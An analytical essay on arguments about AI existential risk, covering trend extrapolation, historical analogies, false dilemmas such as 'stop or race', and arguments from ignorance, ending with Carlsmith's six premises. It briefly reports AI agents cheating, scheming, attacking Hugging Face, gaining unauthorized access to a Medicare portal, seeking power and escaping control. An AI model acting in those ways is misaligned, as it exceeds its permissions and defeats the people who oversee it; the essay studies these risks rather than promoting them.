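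*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to AI risk by a group including Yudkowsky and Soares, observes that when people find a way to automate a task, computers generally come to do it far better than humans. Its examples are protein structure prediction and Go, where AI went within a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest.

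These examples show that human ability is not a natural limit, and they suggest that a plateau at exactly that level would be a coincidence. They are less useful for predicting how quickly AI will surpass us at everything else. The sample leaves out tasks that nobody has automated, and Go, unlike many tasks, has fixed rules, an immediate result and no limit on practice games. Chess fits the pattern of sudden victory less well, because a computer first beat a grandmaster in a tournament in 1988, nine years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

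Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but says there is no compelling argument for expecting it to do so at any particular point, including just below human level. The mathematics supports him. Suppose an ability starts at 1 and doubles in each period, but slows as it approaches a ceiling along an S-shaped curve:

| Periods | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
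| 3 | 8 | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 31.9 | 24.4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 91 |

After three periods, the curves are so close that ordinary measurement errors could hide the difference. After ten, one is more than eleven times as high as another. Anyone with only the early figures would be guessing at where the ceiling was.

The same test counts against the claim that the trend will level off. Every trend of this kind eventually does, but we can't tell from this when it will happen, and a plateau is reassuring only if it comes before AI is dangerous. Anyone who predicts a plateau soon needs a reason, such as a coming shortage of chips, data, electricity or money, and anyone who predicts continued progress needs a reason to think there will be enough of these.

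If we knew only that AI had been improving for seven years, and assumed that we were equally likely to be at any point in the life of the trend, there would be a 50% chance that it would last at least another seven years and about a 12% chance that it would end within a year. The same kind of assumption misled people who counted possible goals, so any information about chips or data should override this calculation. But it is a fair starting point, and it favours neither an imminent end nor endless growth.

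Pinker's point about mechanisms raises a different problem for extrapolation. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical review of the exchange, Robbins (2026) expresses it as the question "Smarter at what?" Alexander answers that abilities tend to rise together. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, researchers have found similar patterns in rats and other animals, and the AI models that are best at translating are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events.

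This is good evidence that progress in AI has been broad. But part of the pattern comes from comparing old models with new ones that are better in almost every way. Shoe size and vocabulary also rise together among children aged three to twelve, but bigger feet don't cause larger vocabularies. METR's tests of research judgement also showed that models have not improved equally at everything. The abilities that matter for existential risk, such as deceiving people or running a long campaign against resistance, might lag behind mathematics or keep pace with it.

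Still, Alexander's argument doesn't require AI to excel at everything, let alone be omniscient. A system could be dangerous if it were much better than people at planning, persuasion and computer hacking, even if it were no better at writing poetry. Pinker's point about experiments is stronger. Finding out how a drug affects people over five years may take five years, however intelligent the machine. This would slow some kinds of progress, but probably not the kinds that depend on writing and testing code.

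Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates claims about the direction of AI from claims about its speed and scale. The distinction suggests a repair:

1. AI has improved at a wide range of tasks over several generations.
2. The causes of this improvement are likely to continue for at least a few more years.
3. Nothing about human ability makes it a natural limit.
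4. Therefore, AI will probably surpass people at many more tasks, though the trend alone doesn't show which ones or when.

Premise 2 is open to dispute, but it is at least the right thing to argue about. A government or company can also act on the conclusion without knowing whether superintelligence is three or thirty years away.

### Evolution, spam filters and perpetual motion

When a trend no longer supports a claim, people often turn to analogies. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes Pinker's complaint that discussions of the AI threat are "unmoored" from the history of technology, among other subjects. Many historical comparisons are available, but each generalizes from a single case. It supports a claim about AI only if AI shares the feature that produced the result in that case.

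In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training with human evolution. Natural selection favoured traits that helped our ancestors leave descendants. It produced people who like sweet food and sex, and who later invented artificial sweeteners and contraceptives. Similarly, training an AI to behave helpfully might produce a system that wants something other than to be helpful, and the difference might appear only when the system has new options.

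The analogy between evolution and AI training works only if both select for results without fixing the motives behind them. They do share this feature, since many different motives could produce the behaviour that developers reward. But developers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead, test a model, choose its training text, tell it what they intend and retrain it when they find a mistake. Humans have also become one of the most numerous large animals on Earth despite using contraception. The analogy therefore shows that training can produce unintended motives, but not how often it will or how harmful they will be.

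Yann LeCun draws the opposite lesson from history. As Koçak and colleagues reconstruct his argument, technological breakthroughs have always led to countermeasures. People would have AI assistants at least as clever as any AI that tried to manipulate them, and these assistants would block it like a spam filter. Breakthroughs would also spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage.

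The analogy holds only if defenders have enough time and skill to respond before the damage is permanent. Spam filters meet this condition because they can learn from thousands of messages and a missed one does little harm. But a filter that stops 99.9% of 10,000 attacks still lets ten through, which would be disastrous if the attacks were engineered plagues. Countermeasures also don't always keep up. More than 60 years after the first intercontinental missiles, no country can reliably stop a large nuclear attack. The assistants might also share the faults of the system they are meant to block, particularly if the same company trained both.

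Roman Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. In the argument as Koçak and colleagues extracted it, keeping such a system safe would require people to write the most complex software ever made, with no bugs for a century or more. The system would continually modify itself and could store parts of its code elsewhere, and people would have no second chance after a fatal mistake.

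A perpetual motion machine is impossible because it would break well-tested laws of physics. Nobody has found a comparable law against controlling AI, so Yampolskiy's analogy between the two fails on this point. The rest of his argument shows only that nobody could guarantee permanent safety. Engineers build safe bridges without being able to guarantee that they will stand for ever, and most software bugs don't kill anyone.

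The same material contains a better argument, about risks that build up over time. If the chance of losing control were 1% a year, humanity would have about a 37% chance of getting through a century without losing control (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366). If it were 0.01% a year, the chance of getting through would be about 99%. Control therefore has to be extremely good and stay that way, though it doesn't have to be perfect. Yampolskiy's claim that there is no second chance is also a strong objection to LeCun, whose cat-and-mouse game assumes that humanity survives each round.

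### Failed prophecies of doom

Perhaps the most popular analogy compares people who fear AI with earlier prophets of disaster. Some predicted that hundreds of millions of people would die of famine in the 1970s because of overpopulation, and others that some new invention would ruin society. On this analogy, people who fear AI are presumably wrong because the earlier prophets were wrong.

In a 2024 essay about an old panic over coffee, Alexander replied that anyone who cites false alarms has to show that AI is more like them, because people have also worried about things that did happen. In January 1986, for example, engineers warned that cold weather made it dangerous to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. It broke apart the next day, killing all seven people on board.

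A list of past predictions is unrepresentative if it leaves out the ones that came true. A correct prediction of human extinction could never be added to the list, because nobody would be left to add it. Every prediction of extinction that people can look back on must therefore have failed, even if some of the dangers were serious.

If a way of reasoning has produced many false alarms, its next alarm deserves less trust. Past false alarms therefore count against warnings about AI only if both rest on the same kind of reasoning. Sometimes they may, as when someone extends a curve without asking what drives it. But the fear of coffee, for example, has little in common with the fear of AI.

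Alexander can consistently reject this argument and still hold Pinker's failed predictions against him, because those predictions came from one person, about one technology, apparently for much the same reasons. Three such failures are some evidence that those reasons are poor guides to when AI will stall. But anyone who predicts "more of the same" will be right every year until the trend ends, so the failures don't show that AI will never stall.

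The same standard applies to people who warn about AI. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) discusses *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander helped to write. Pinker notes that 2027, then about six weeks away, was the year its authors thought most likely when they published it in 2025, though their median estimates were somewhat later. The scenario has an AI kill almost everyone in mid-2030, so an uneventful 2027 would not refute it. But an uneventful 2027 would count against the authors' judgement of how fast AI was advancing, and it would be reasonable to trust their later dates less.

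### Verdicts

Staged tests are evidence only that a behaviour is possible or that one model is more prone to it than another. Summerfield and colleagues' criticism is sound because they claim only that the research they reviewed could not support strong conclusions about scheming. The claim that "AI agents cheat" supports a useful conclusion only if we know which model cheated, on which tasks and how often. Small cheats are a reason to test a model before giving it more responsibility, but they aren't enough to conclude that it will cheat in serious ways.

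A model's clean record puts an upper limit on how often the model fails in similar conditions, but it cannot show that much more powerful systems will be safe.

Alexander's extrapolation is sound if it leaves open the timing and the range of abilities. The argument that AI will stop short of danger because all trends level off cannot be fixed, though a sceptic could argue instead from a specific shortage or limit. Pinker's argument about mechanisms is sound if it claims only that progress can be uneven and that experiments take time. Bensinger and colleagues' argument is sound if it claims only that human ability is not an upper limit for AI.

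Each of the four analogies still supports a weaker conclusion. Evolution shows that selecting for results can produce unintended motives. The history of countermeasures gives some hope of defending against attacks that leave time to recover. Yampolskiy's argument shows that nobody can promise permanent safety, but not that control is impossible. The failed prophecies justify asking for good evidence before believing the next one.

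## Which choices in the debate are false dilemmas?

Writers on both sides of the AI risk debate often offer only two options, such as stopping AI development or developing it as fast as possible. Some of these choices are false dilemmas.

You can spot most false dilemmas by asking whether both options could be false and whether both could be true. For example, a restaurant described as "either cheap or good" could be both or neither, so learning that it is cheap doesn't settle whether the food is bad. "Cheap" and "not cheap" are contradictories, meaning exactly one must be true, so no third option is missing.

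A dilemma can also be real for practical reasons. Two compatible projects may need the same money, or a middle option may exist but not last. In a price war, a shop could set its prices halfway between its old ones and its rival's. But if every customer buys from the cheapest seller, the shop will soon have to match the rival or close. Anyone who alleges a false dilemma therefore has to show that the omitted option would work.

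### Present harms or future catastrophe

*Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of the British House of Lords also warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers, but added that nobody could rule out a catastrophe.

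AI's present harms and its existential risk could easily both be real. They may even be connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harms AI does now can make other existential risks worse. For example, a society full of AI-generated misinformation might respond badly to an engineered plague.

The critics' better argument is that worrying about one danger leaves less attention for the other. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Distraction Argument. Condensed, it runs:

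1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - It increases hype and investment in AI.
   - It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation.
   - It lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
   - It leads politicians to concentrate on laws about future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from dealing with the harms AI causes today.
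3. Therefore, talk of existential risk distracts people from dealing with those harms.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that talk of existential risk causes any of the four effects. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but they think the release of ChatGPT explains both the funding and the concern about existential risk. Executives are prominent in AI policy, but they have long been prominent in tobacco and energy policy too, where they usually play risks down.

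They find little evidence that companies steer discussion towards the future. When Google's Gemini model produced biased and historically inaccurate images, the company's chief executive called them "unacceptable", and Google took the feature offline. In 2024, California's governor signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk.

They also reject premise 2, because attention is not fixed and new investment could pay for work on both kinds of harm. They concede that there may be some trade-offs. Cleaning up training data, for instance, could reduce bias but might do little to prevent extinction.

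These replies show that critics have not proved their case, but several rest on one or two examples. We can't infer from one governor's decisions what legislatures would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. Swoboda and colleagues also cite evidence that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while worry about extinction rose, but interest might have grown faster without that worry.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about existential risk draws individual readers' attention away from immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read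 nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. A dagger marks changes that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the large number of tests.

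| Rating | Scale | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28† | +0.25† |
| AI can cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18† | +0.12 |
| Immediate harms are likely | 1–10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harms would matter | 1–10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The drop of 0.42 is the only result that suggests distraction. It narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction (p = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05) and did not reappear in the larger third experiment. The figures from that experiment imply a 95% range of about −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as 0.42 looks unlikely. Participants also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

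But five headlines are little exposure compared with years of news, and the Distraction Argument is mostly about companies and governments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to funding, political agendas or regulators' attention. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* therefore overstates the evidence when it cites this study to show that the claim of distraction "simply is not true".

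Critics could use budgets to support the argument that concern about extinction distracts from present harms, but they would need to find that spending on present harms fell, or that it grew more slowly than at similar foundations that ignored extinction. A smaller share of the budget is not enough. Suppose a foundation spends $8 million a year on present harms and $2 million on extinction, and later spends $9 million and $7 million. The share for present harms has fallen from 80% to 56%, but the amount has risen by $1 million.

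In legislation, evidence of a trade-off would include bills on present harms that stalled when lawmakers took up bills about future AI. A record of a regulator moving staff from discrimination cases to extinction scenarios would be stronger evidence, because it would show what caused the change. Such trade-offs probably occur in some places, since regulators have limited staff and legislatures have limited time. Where they do, the dilemma is real, but only for that institution and budget.

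### Human failings or AI

Other critics say that the danger comes from people, not AI. Swoboda and colleagues quote the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who blamed "the natural stupidity of believing the hype". They call this line of thought the Argument from Human Frailty. Condensed, it runs:

1. AI can cause an existential catastrophe only if people are ignorant, careless or malicious.
2. People can therefore reduce the risk by reducing these failings.
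3. There are good reasons to reduce them anyway.
4. Therefore, there is little need to spend much on studying AI takeover.

Even if premise 1 is true, AI can still be part of the cause. A kitchen fire may need both a careless cook and flammable curtains, so a sensible landlord will replace the curtains. If better security and safer training would each independently halve the risk from AI, doing both would cut it to a quarter.

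Swoboda and colleagues also question premise 1. Several research groups might each act sensibly but publish results that are dangerous in combination. A defender could call their failure to coordinate a human failing. But if every bad outcome counts as a human failing, premise 1 is trivially true of all technology and doesn't help anyone decide what to fix. Finding out which failings matter most would require studying how a takeover could happen, yet the argument's conclusion is that such study is hardly necessary.

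Their other objection is that people may be unable to overcome their failings. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, both pioneers of AI, disagree so much about the risk that at least one of them must be badly wrong.

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents produced a similar dispute. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, report that security specialists mostly blamed careless companies, while people who work on AI safety mostly blamed agents with bad aims. Kapoor and Narayanan think both accounts offer lessons. Known methods of control would have prevented the attack, but controlling more capable agents will take new research. They would put extra money into control before alignment, the effort to give AI systems the right aims, but this priority leaves room for both.

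In June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to a data portal run by Australia's Medicare system, and OpenAI told the government 12 weeks later in an email to a public inbox. Korman (2026) argues in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* that mundane lapses like this are the real danger, and that the "doomers" make that danger worse by treating alignment as the only hope. Korman cites an OpenAI researcher known as Roon, who wrote that in the long run the only recourse is to make AI systems not want to do bad things.

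Concluding from Roon's remark that security is pointless would be a false dilemma. A barrier that couldn't hold a superintelligence can still stop today's agents and give people more time to work on alignment. But Korman also neglects the possibility that haste or cost-cutting explains OpenAI's lapses, since companies in many industries have had poor security without anyone there fearing a superintelligence.

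### Normal technology or imminent superintelligence

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal", so the word allows for enormous effects. They contrast their view with an idea that *AI 2027* takes seriously, that AI is something like a separate species and may become superintelligent.

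Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, explain that AI does good or harm only when people put it to use, which takes many steps that institutions can influence. They expect its effects to be gradual even if its abilities grow quickly, because laws, habits and organizations change slowly. By this reasoning, a disappointing new model is not evidence for their view, nor is a breakthrough such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis evidence against it.

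AI might be neither as important as electricity nor quick to become superintelligent. Its effects could be smaller than electricity's, or it could take several decades to reach superintelligence. A person can also reject the idea of superintelligence and still worry that pursuing it could cause harm, as Newport does in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*.

Both views could also be right about different periods. In November 2025, authors from the two camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can, but faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that if developers built and deployed strong AGI within a decade, the result would not be normal at all. The three *AI 2027* authors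 gave median dates for strong AGI between 2030 and 2035.

Narayanan and Kapoor defend the dilemma by warning that people who mix the two views may contradict themselves, because each is a connected account of how technology affects society. For example, someone who expects vastly superhuman AI but only slow social change has to explain why such systems couldn't get round the obstacles to faster change. The other camp agrees that the divide is deep. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls the disagreement "paradigmatic", because the group expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and soon overcome any supposed limits.

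Some combinations of views are consistent, however. Narayanan and Kapoor say their arguments about the economy and about safety overlap so little that a reader can accept one set without the other. So a reader could expect slow economic change and still fear losing control of AI.

In 2025 they also thought that if they were wrong, they would probably be wrong "wholesale". Yet in September 2026 they revised only part of their view. They admitted that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at cybersecurity. They kept their claim that warning signs would appear early, because agents had misbehaved conspicuously long before they could do serious harm.

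Williams divides belief in imminent superintelligence into three claims, which makes the positions between the two views easier to see. The claims are that AI will do most of the work of building better AI within a few years, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person, and that those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive.

Williams doubts all three but thinks the best objections concern only speed and scale. A sceptic can therefore expect AI to take over more and more research, surpass people at many tasks and transform society over several decades. Williams points out that sceptics have been too cautious before. In 2022, forecasters with strong records gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but it won one.

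One could reply that speed matters most, because institutions that can adapt to a change over 40 years may fail if it takes four. Either AI will change faster than institutions can adapt or it will not, so this version of the dilemma is real. But governments don't have to resolve it before they act. In their joint statement, both camps supported independent audits and whistleblower protection, and opposed giving current AI systems autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons.

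### Stop or race

The most consequential false dilemma is the choice between stopping the development of more powerful AI and racing to build it first. One slogan for stopping, "If anyone builds it, everyone dies", is the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. It leaves out the possibility that people survive a superintelligence because its developers gave it good aims or because it had no reason to kill anyone.

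The book's argument is more careful than its title, since it concerns superintelligence built with anything like current methods and understanding. That leaves the option of stopping until both have improved. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano has called for such a pause, until alignment and security are much better. People who reject the slogan don't have to support a race either. The philosopher William MacAskill, a critic of the book, writes in a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that it will be "extremely valuable" to have the option of slowing AI development.

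The opposing slogan is "If we pause, China wins". In standard form:

1. The United States must either race or pause.
2. If it pauses, China will build superintelligence first.
3. (Unstated) That would be worse than the dangers of racing.
4. Therefore, the United States should race.

Premise 1 leaves out the option of slowing down. Premise 2 holds only if China would not pause too and the pause would last longer than the American lead. If the United States were 12 months ahead and paused for four months while China kept its pace, the United States would still be eight months ahead.

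Premise 3 ignores the possibility that a country could build a superintelligence, lose control of it, and win nothing. President Trump's claim to the United Nations that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins", quoted in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026), ignores the same possibility.

A defender of the dilemma can answer that the middle options would not last. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from 1,171 employees of AI companies, says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The table illustrates this pressure with invented scores for how well a developer does.

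| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer slows down | 3 | 1 |
| Developer races | 4 | 2 |

The developer scores one point more by racing, whatever the rival does. If the rival reasons the same way, both race and score 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by slowing down together. They could both slow down, but this would be unstable because each could gain a point by racing instead.

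If an agreement penalizes racing by two points, racing scores 2 when the rival slows down and 0 when the rival also races, so slowing down is better either way. The dilemma is therefore real only while nobody can detect and punish racing. The letter asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for setting a deliberate pace.

Within one country, a law can change how companies develop AI. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies find profitable.

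Several proposals in 2026 sought a middle course between stopping AI development and racing ahead. In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for outside evaluators inside AI companies, limits on the pace of progress agreed among democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He considers earlier calls for a pause premature because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.

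In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) followed in November with an outline for legislation that includes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and had already begun working with outside evaluators. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company also delayed a training run. Meanwhile, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is much easier to agree on than a limit on AI development, but it suggests that some cooperation is possible.

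A middle option can be so close to one extreme that it makes little difference. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a 60-to-90-day waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day version would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Delaying one training run by six weeks would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days. These are uncertain medians from a model built by Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, but they suggest that small delays might change a race very little.

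Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and therefore probably requires an international agreement. Lifland would pause research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If negotiations failed, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland thus answers the objection "If we pause, China wins" by making a long pause depend on what China does.

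Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. That is a good objection to a long pause by democracies alone, but not to a pause that China joins and others can verify. Amodei and Lifland both want to slow down, but they disagree about how much time safety research needs and whether getting that time requires a deal with China.

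### Verdicts

The Distraction Argument is sound only if it is weakened to the claim that worry about extinction can take time or money from work on present harms when the total time or money is fixed. Critics would have to show this case by case. Hoes and Gilardi's argument is sound if it is limited to the short-term effect of headlines on individuals. The Argument from Human Frailty is sound if it concludes only that reducing carelessness and misuse would reduce the risk from AI.

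Narayanan and Kapoor's case against a middle ground gives good reason to check that a mixed view is consistent, but it doesn't rule out every mixed view. Williams argues that people can accept the direction of AI without accepting the predicted speed, and that argument is sound as stated.

Neither "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" nor "If we pause, China wins" shows that stopping and racing are the only options. The first supports a weaker conclusion, that nobody should build a superintelligence until there is good evidence that people can do so safely. The second is sound if it means that the United States could lose its lead by pausing alone for a long time. However, competitive pressure makes a middle course unlikely to last unless someone can enforce it.

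## What follows from not knowing how dangerous AI is?

Nobody knows how dangerous AI is, and both sides of the dispute over how fast to develop it sometimes treat this ignorance as support for their own view. Some people argue that AI won't be catastrophic because nobody has shown that it will be, while others argue that it will be catastrophic because nobody has shown that it's safe.

Both of these are arguments from ignorance. Their premises are true, because nobody has a proof either way, but their conclusions can't both be true, so this kind of reasoning doesn't work.

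### When finding nothing is evidence

As in the dry-rot example, failing to find a danger is evidence against it only if the search would probably have found it. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), Scott Alexander recalls doctors saying there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between people. They had looked through the literature, but nobody had yet studied the question.

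We can calculate how much a search should reassure us. Let *p* be the probability of a danger before the search, and *d* the chance that the search would find the danger if it existed. If the search never raises a false alarm and finds nothing, the probability of the danger becomes:

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency. If the tests would detect it 90% of the time, a clean result lowers the probability to about 1%. If they would detect it only 10% of the time, the probability falls only to about 9%. Someone who says there is no evidence that AI could escape human control therefore has to say how people looked for that evidence and what their methods would have detected.

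The same goes for the lack of proof that AI is safe. If able researchers have tried for years to make an AI system reliably safe and failed, that is some evidence that the problem is hard. The lack of a solution is much weaker evidence if hardly anyone has tried. It doesn't follow in either case that a catastrophe will happen.

### Who has to prove what?

People often try to win this kind of dispute by giving the other side the burden of proof. *AI Survival Stories*, by Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, does so openly. It describes several ways humanity might survive powerful AI, and says this approach makes sceptics explain how we will survive instead of merely criticizing arguments for doom.

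If someone worried about AI tells a sceptic to explain how we will survive, the sceptic could just as easily tell them to explain how we will die. When the question is what to believe, both demands are fair. Anyone who gives a probability of catastrophe, whether 0.1% or 90%, needs reasons for it, and an opponent's failure to give good reasons leaves the question open.

The burden of proof for action can differ from the burden of proof for belief, because it depends on which mistake would be worse. An aviation regulator makes a manufacturer show that a new aircraft is safe before it carries passengers, even if the regulator doesn't expect it to crash. A criminal court makes the prosecution prove its case, so jurors may acquit someone they think is probably guilty.

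For AI, we have to compare what we lose by taking a precaution with the harm it might prevent. If a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as that loss, the precaution is worth taking if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. The losses from delay include the deaths of patients who needed a medicine that AI would have helped to discover. Requiring developers to show that their systems are safe can be sensible, but only if "show" means giving strong evidence rather than a guarantee.

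### Does a forecaster have to know the steps?

The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argues that predictions of superintelligence by 2030 are baseless. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, quotes the argument from a video and replies to it. In standard form, it runs:

1. People expect AI to become smarter than us soon because they think machines will be able to build smarter machines.
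2. Nobody can say exactly what a machine would have to do to build a machine smarter than us.
3. (Unstated) If nobody can say exactly how to build something, there is no rational basis for expecting it.
4. Therefore, there is no rational basis for concern that AI will become smarter than us.

Hattiangadi supports premise 2 by pointing out that people who knew how to build such a machine would already have built it. Häggström replies that this is true of every technology that doesn't exist yet, so the argument proves too much. Economists expect growth partly because they expect new technology, and by Hattiangadi's reasoning their forecasts would be baseless too.

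Häggström also gives an example from nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In August 1939, before anyone knew how to build an atomic bomb, Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons. If premise 3 were true, Roosevelt should have ignored their warning.

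Hattiangadi could answer that the physicists had more evidence in 1939 than people who predict superintelligence have now, since they had recently learned that uranium atoms could split and release a great deal of energy. That is a fair distinction, but drawing it means giving up premise 3, because the physicists had good evidence without knowing every step. The question would then be how good the evidence about AI is, including its record of improvement and METR's estimate that it may be doubling the pace of research at Anthropic.

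Premise 3 is especially doubtful for AI, because developers train models without specifying the operations those models will perform. Farmers likewise bred faster horses and woollier sheep for centuries without knowing any genetics.

A more charitable version of Hattiangadi's argument would focus on what present methods leave out. In a research seminar abstract, Hattiangadi argues that building a "true AGI" requires a better account of distinctively human intelligence, including the capacity for moral action. This might be a reason to doubt that current methods will produce a mind like ours, but if the orthogonality thesis is right, it is little reassurance about safety.

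The argument is also useful against overconfidence about dates. Machines might one day improve themselves, but we can't infer from this whether they will surpass us by 2030, by 2060 or at all. Häggström accepts a similar point from the writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who said that a Stone Age forecaster able to predict the wheel would already know what a wheel looked like. Häggström takes this as a reason for humility about predictions, whereas Hattiangadi takes it as a reason not to worry.

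### "Nobody knows, so it will be fine"

Alexander calls a similar mistake the safe uncertainty fallacy, which is to argue that a situation will be fine because it is so uncertain that nobody can predict anything about it. In 2023 he accused the economist Tyler Cowen of this. Cowen had written that nobody foresaw the effects of fire or the printing press, that nobody can foresee those of AI, and that existential risk from AI is a "distant possibility", like every other imaginable future. Cowen concluded that "we should take the plunge".

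Alexander looks for a better argument behind Cowen's words by imagining that astronomers see a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would have any idea what would happen, but few people would find that reassuring.

One possible defence of Cowen is that disasters almost never kill all of humanity, so we should assume that AI won't either unless we have strong evidence that it will. Alexander replies that the answer depends on which past cases we count. Humanity has survived perhaps a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture, which suggests a risk near zero. But Alexander also counts about a dozen times when a more intelligent human species replaced an earlier one, which suggests a risk near 100%.

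The forum post *Formalizing the “AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous” argument* proposes another starting point, that the total value of what humans consume has grown for about 12,000 years. But according to a footnote, the curve fitted to this trend makes no predictions for 2047 or later. Commenters thought such rules of thumb were reasonable for deciding whether a subject deserves attention, but no substitute for examining the arguments.

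Another defence is that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, so its probability is about 1%. This is the principle of indifference again, and the answer depends on how we divide the possibilities. By the same reasoning, we could lower our estimate of the danger from the alien starship just by thinking of more things the aliens might want.

Alexander makes a related mistake in saying that anyone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. Ignorance alone justifies neither 50% nor zero. Someone who knows nothing about a stranger's car can't give 50% each to its being red, blue and green.

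Cowen's better argument is that people usually did well to adopt new technologies without knowing where they would lead. The repaired argument recommends going ahead when we can notice and correct mistakes. For example, when a town burned down, people in neighbouring towns learned to build in stone. Häggström agrees that trial and error has served humanity well overall, but points out that someone has to survive the error to learn from it. Whether Cowen's advice applies to AI therefore depends on whether anyone would survive AI's worst failures.

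### Can anyone test a prediction of doom?

Critics also object that claims of doom are unscientific because nobody could test them. Nobody would survive to confirm a correct prediction, and as long as no disaster had happened, believers could say it was still to come.

A good objection to the bare claim that AI will destroy us some day is that nothing we could observe would count against it. "AI will never destroy us" has a similar problem, because no number of safe years would prove it. A prediction is easier to test if it includes a date and some events that should happen first. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends investigating separate claims about how AI could cause harm, and making clear what further argument is needed to get from each claim to a permanent catastrophe.

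*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) does much of this. Carlsmith chose 2070 as a deadline partly because many readers, or their children, should live to see whether the claims were right. One claim is that AI systems will seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage, which people would still be alive to notice.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith's argument has six premises, all about what will happen by 2070. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

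| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power. | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build such systems. | 80% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still seem worth using. | 40% |
| 4. Some of these systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% |
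| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered. | 40% |
| 6. The result is an existential catastrophe. | 95% |

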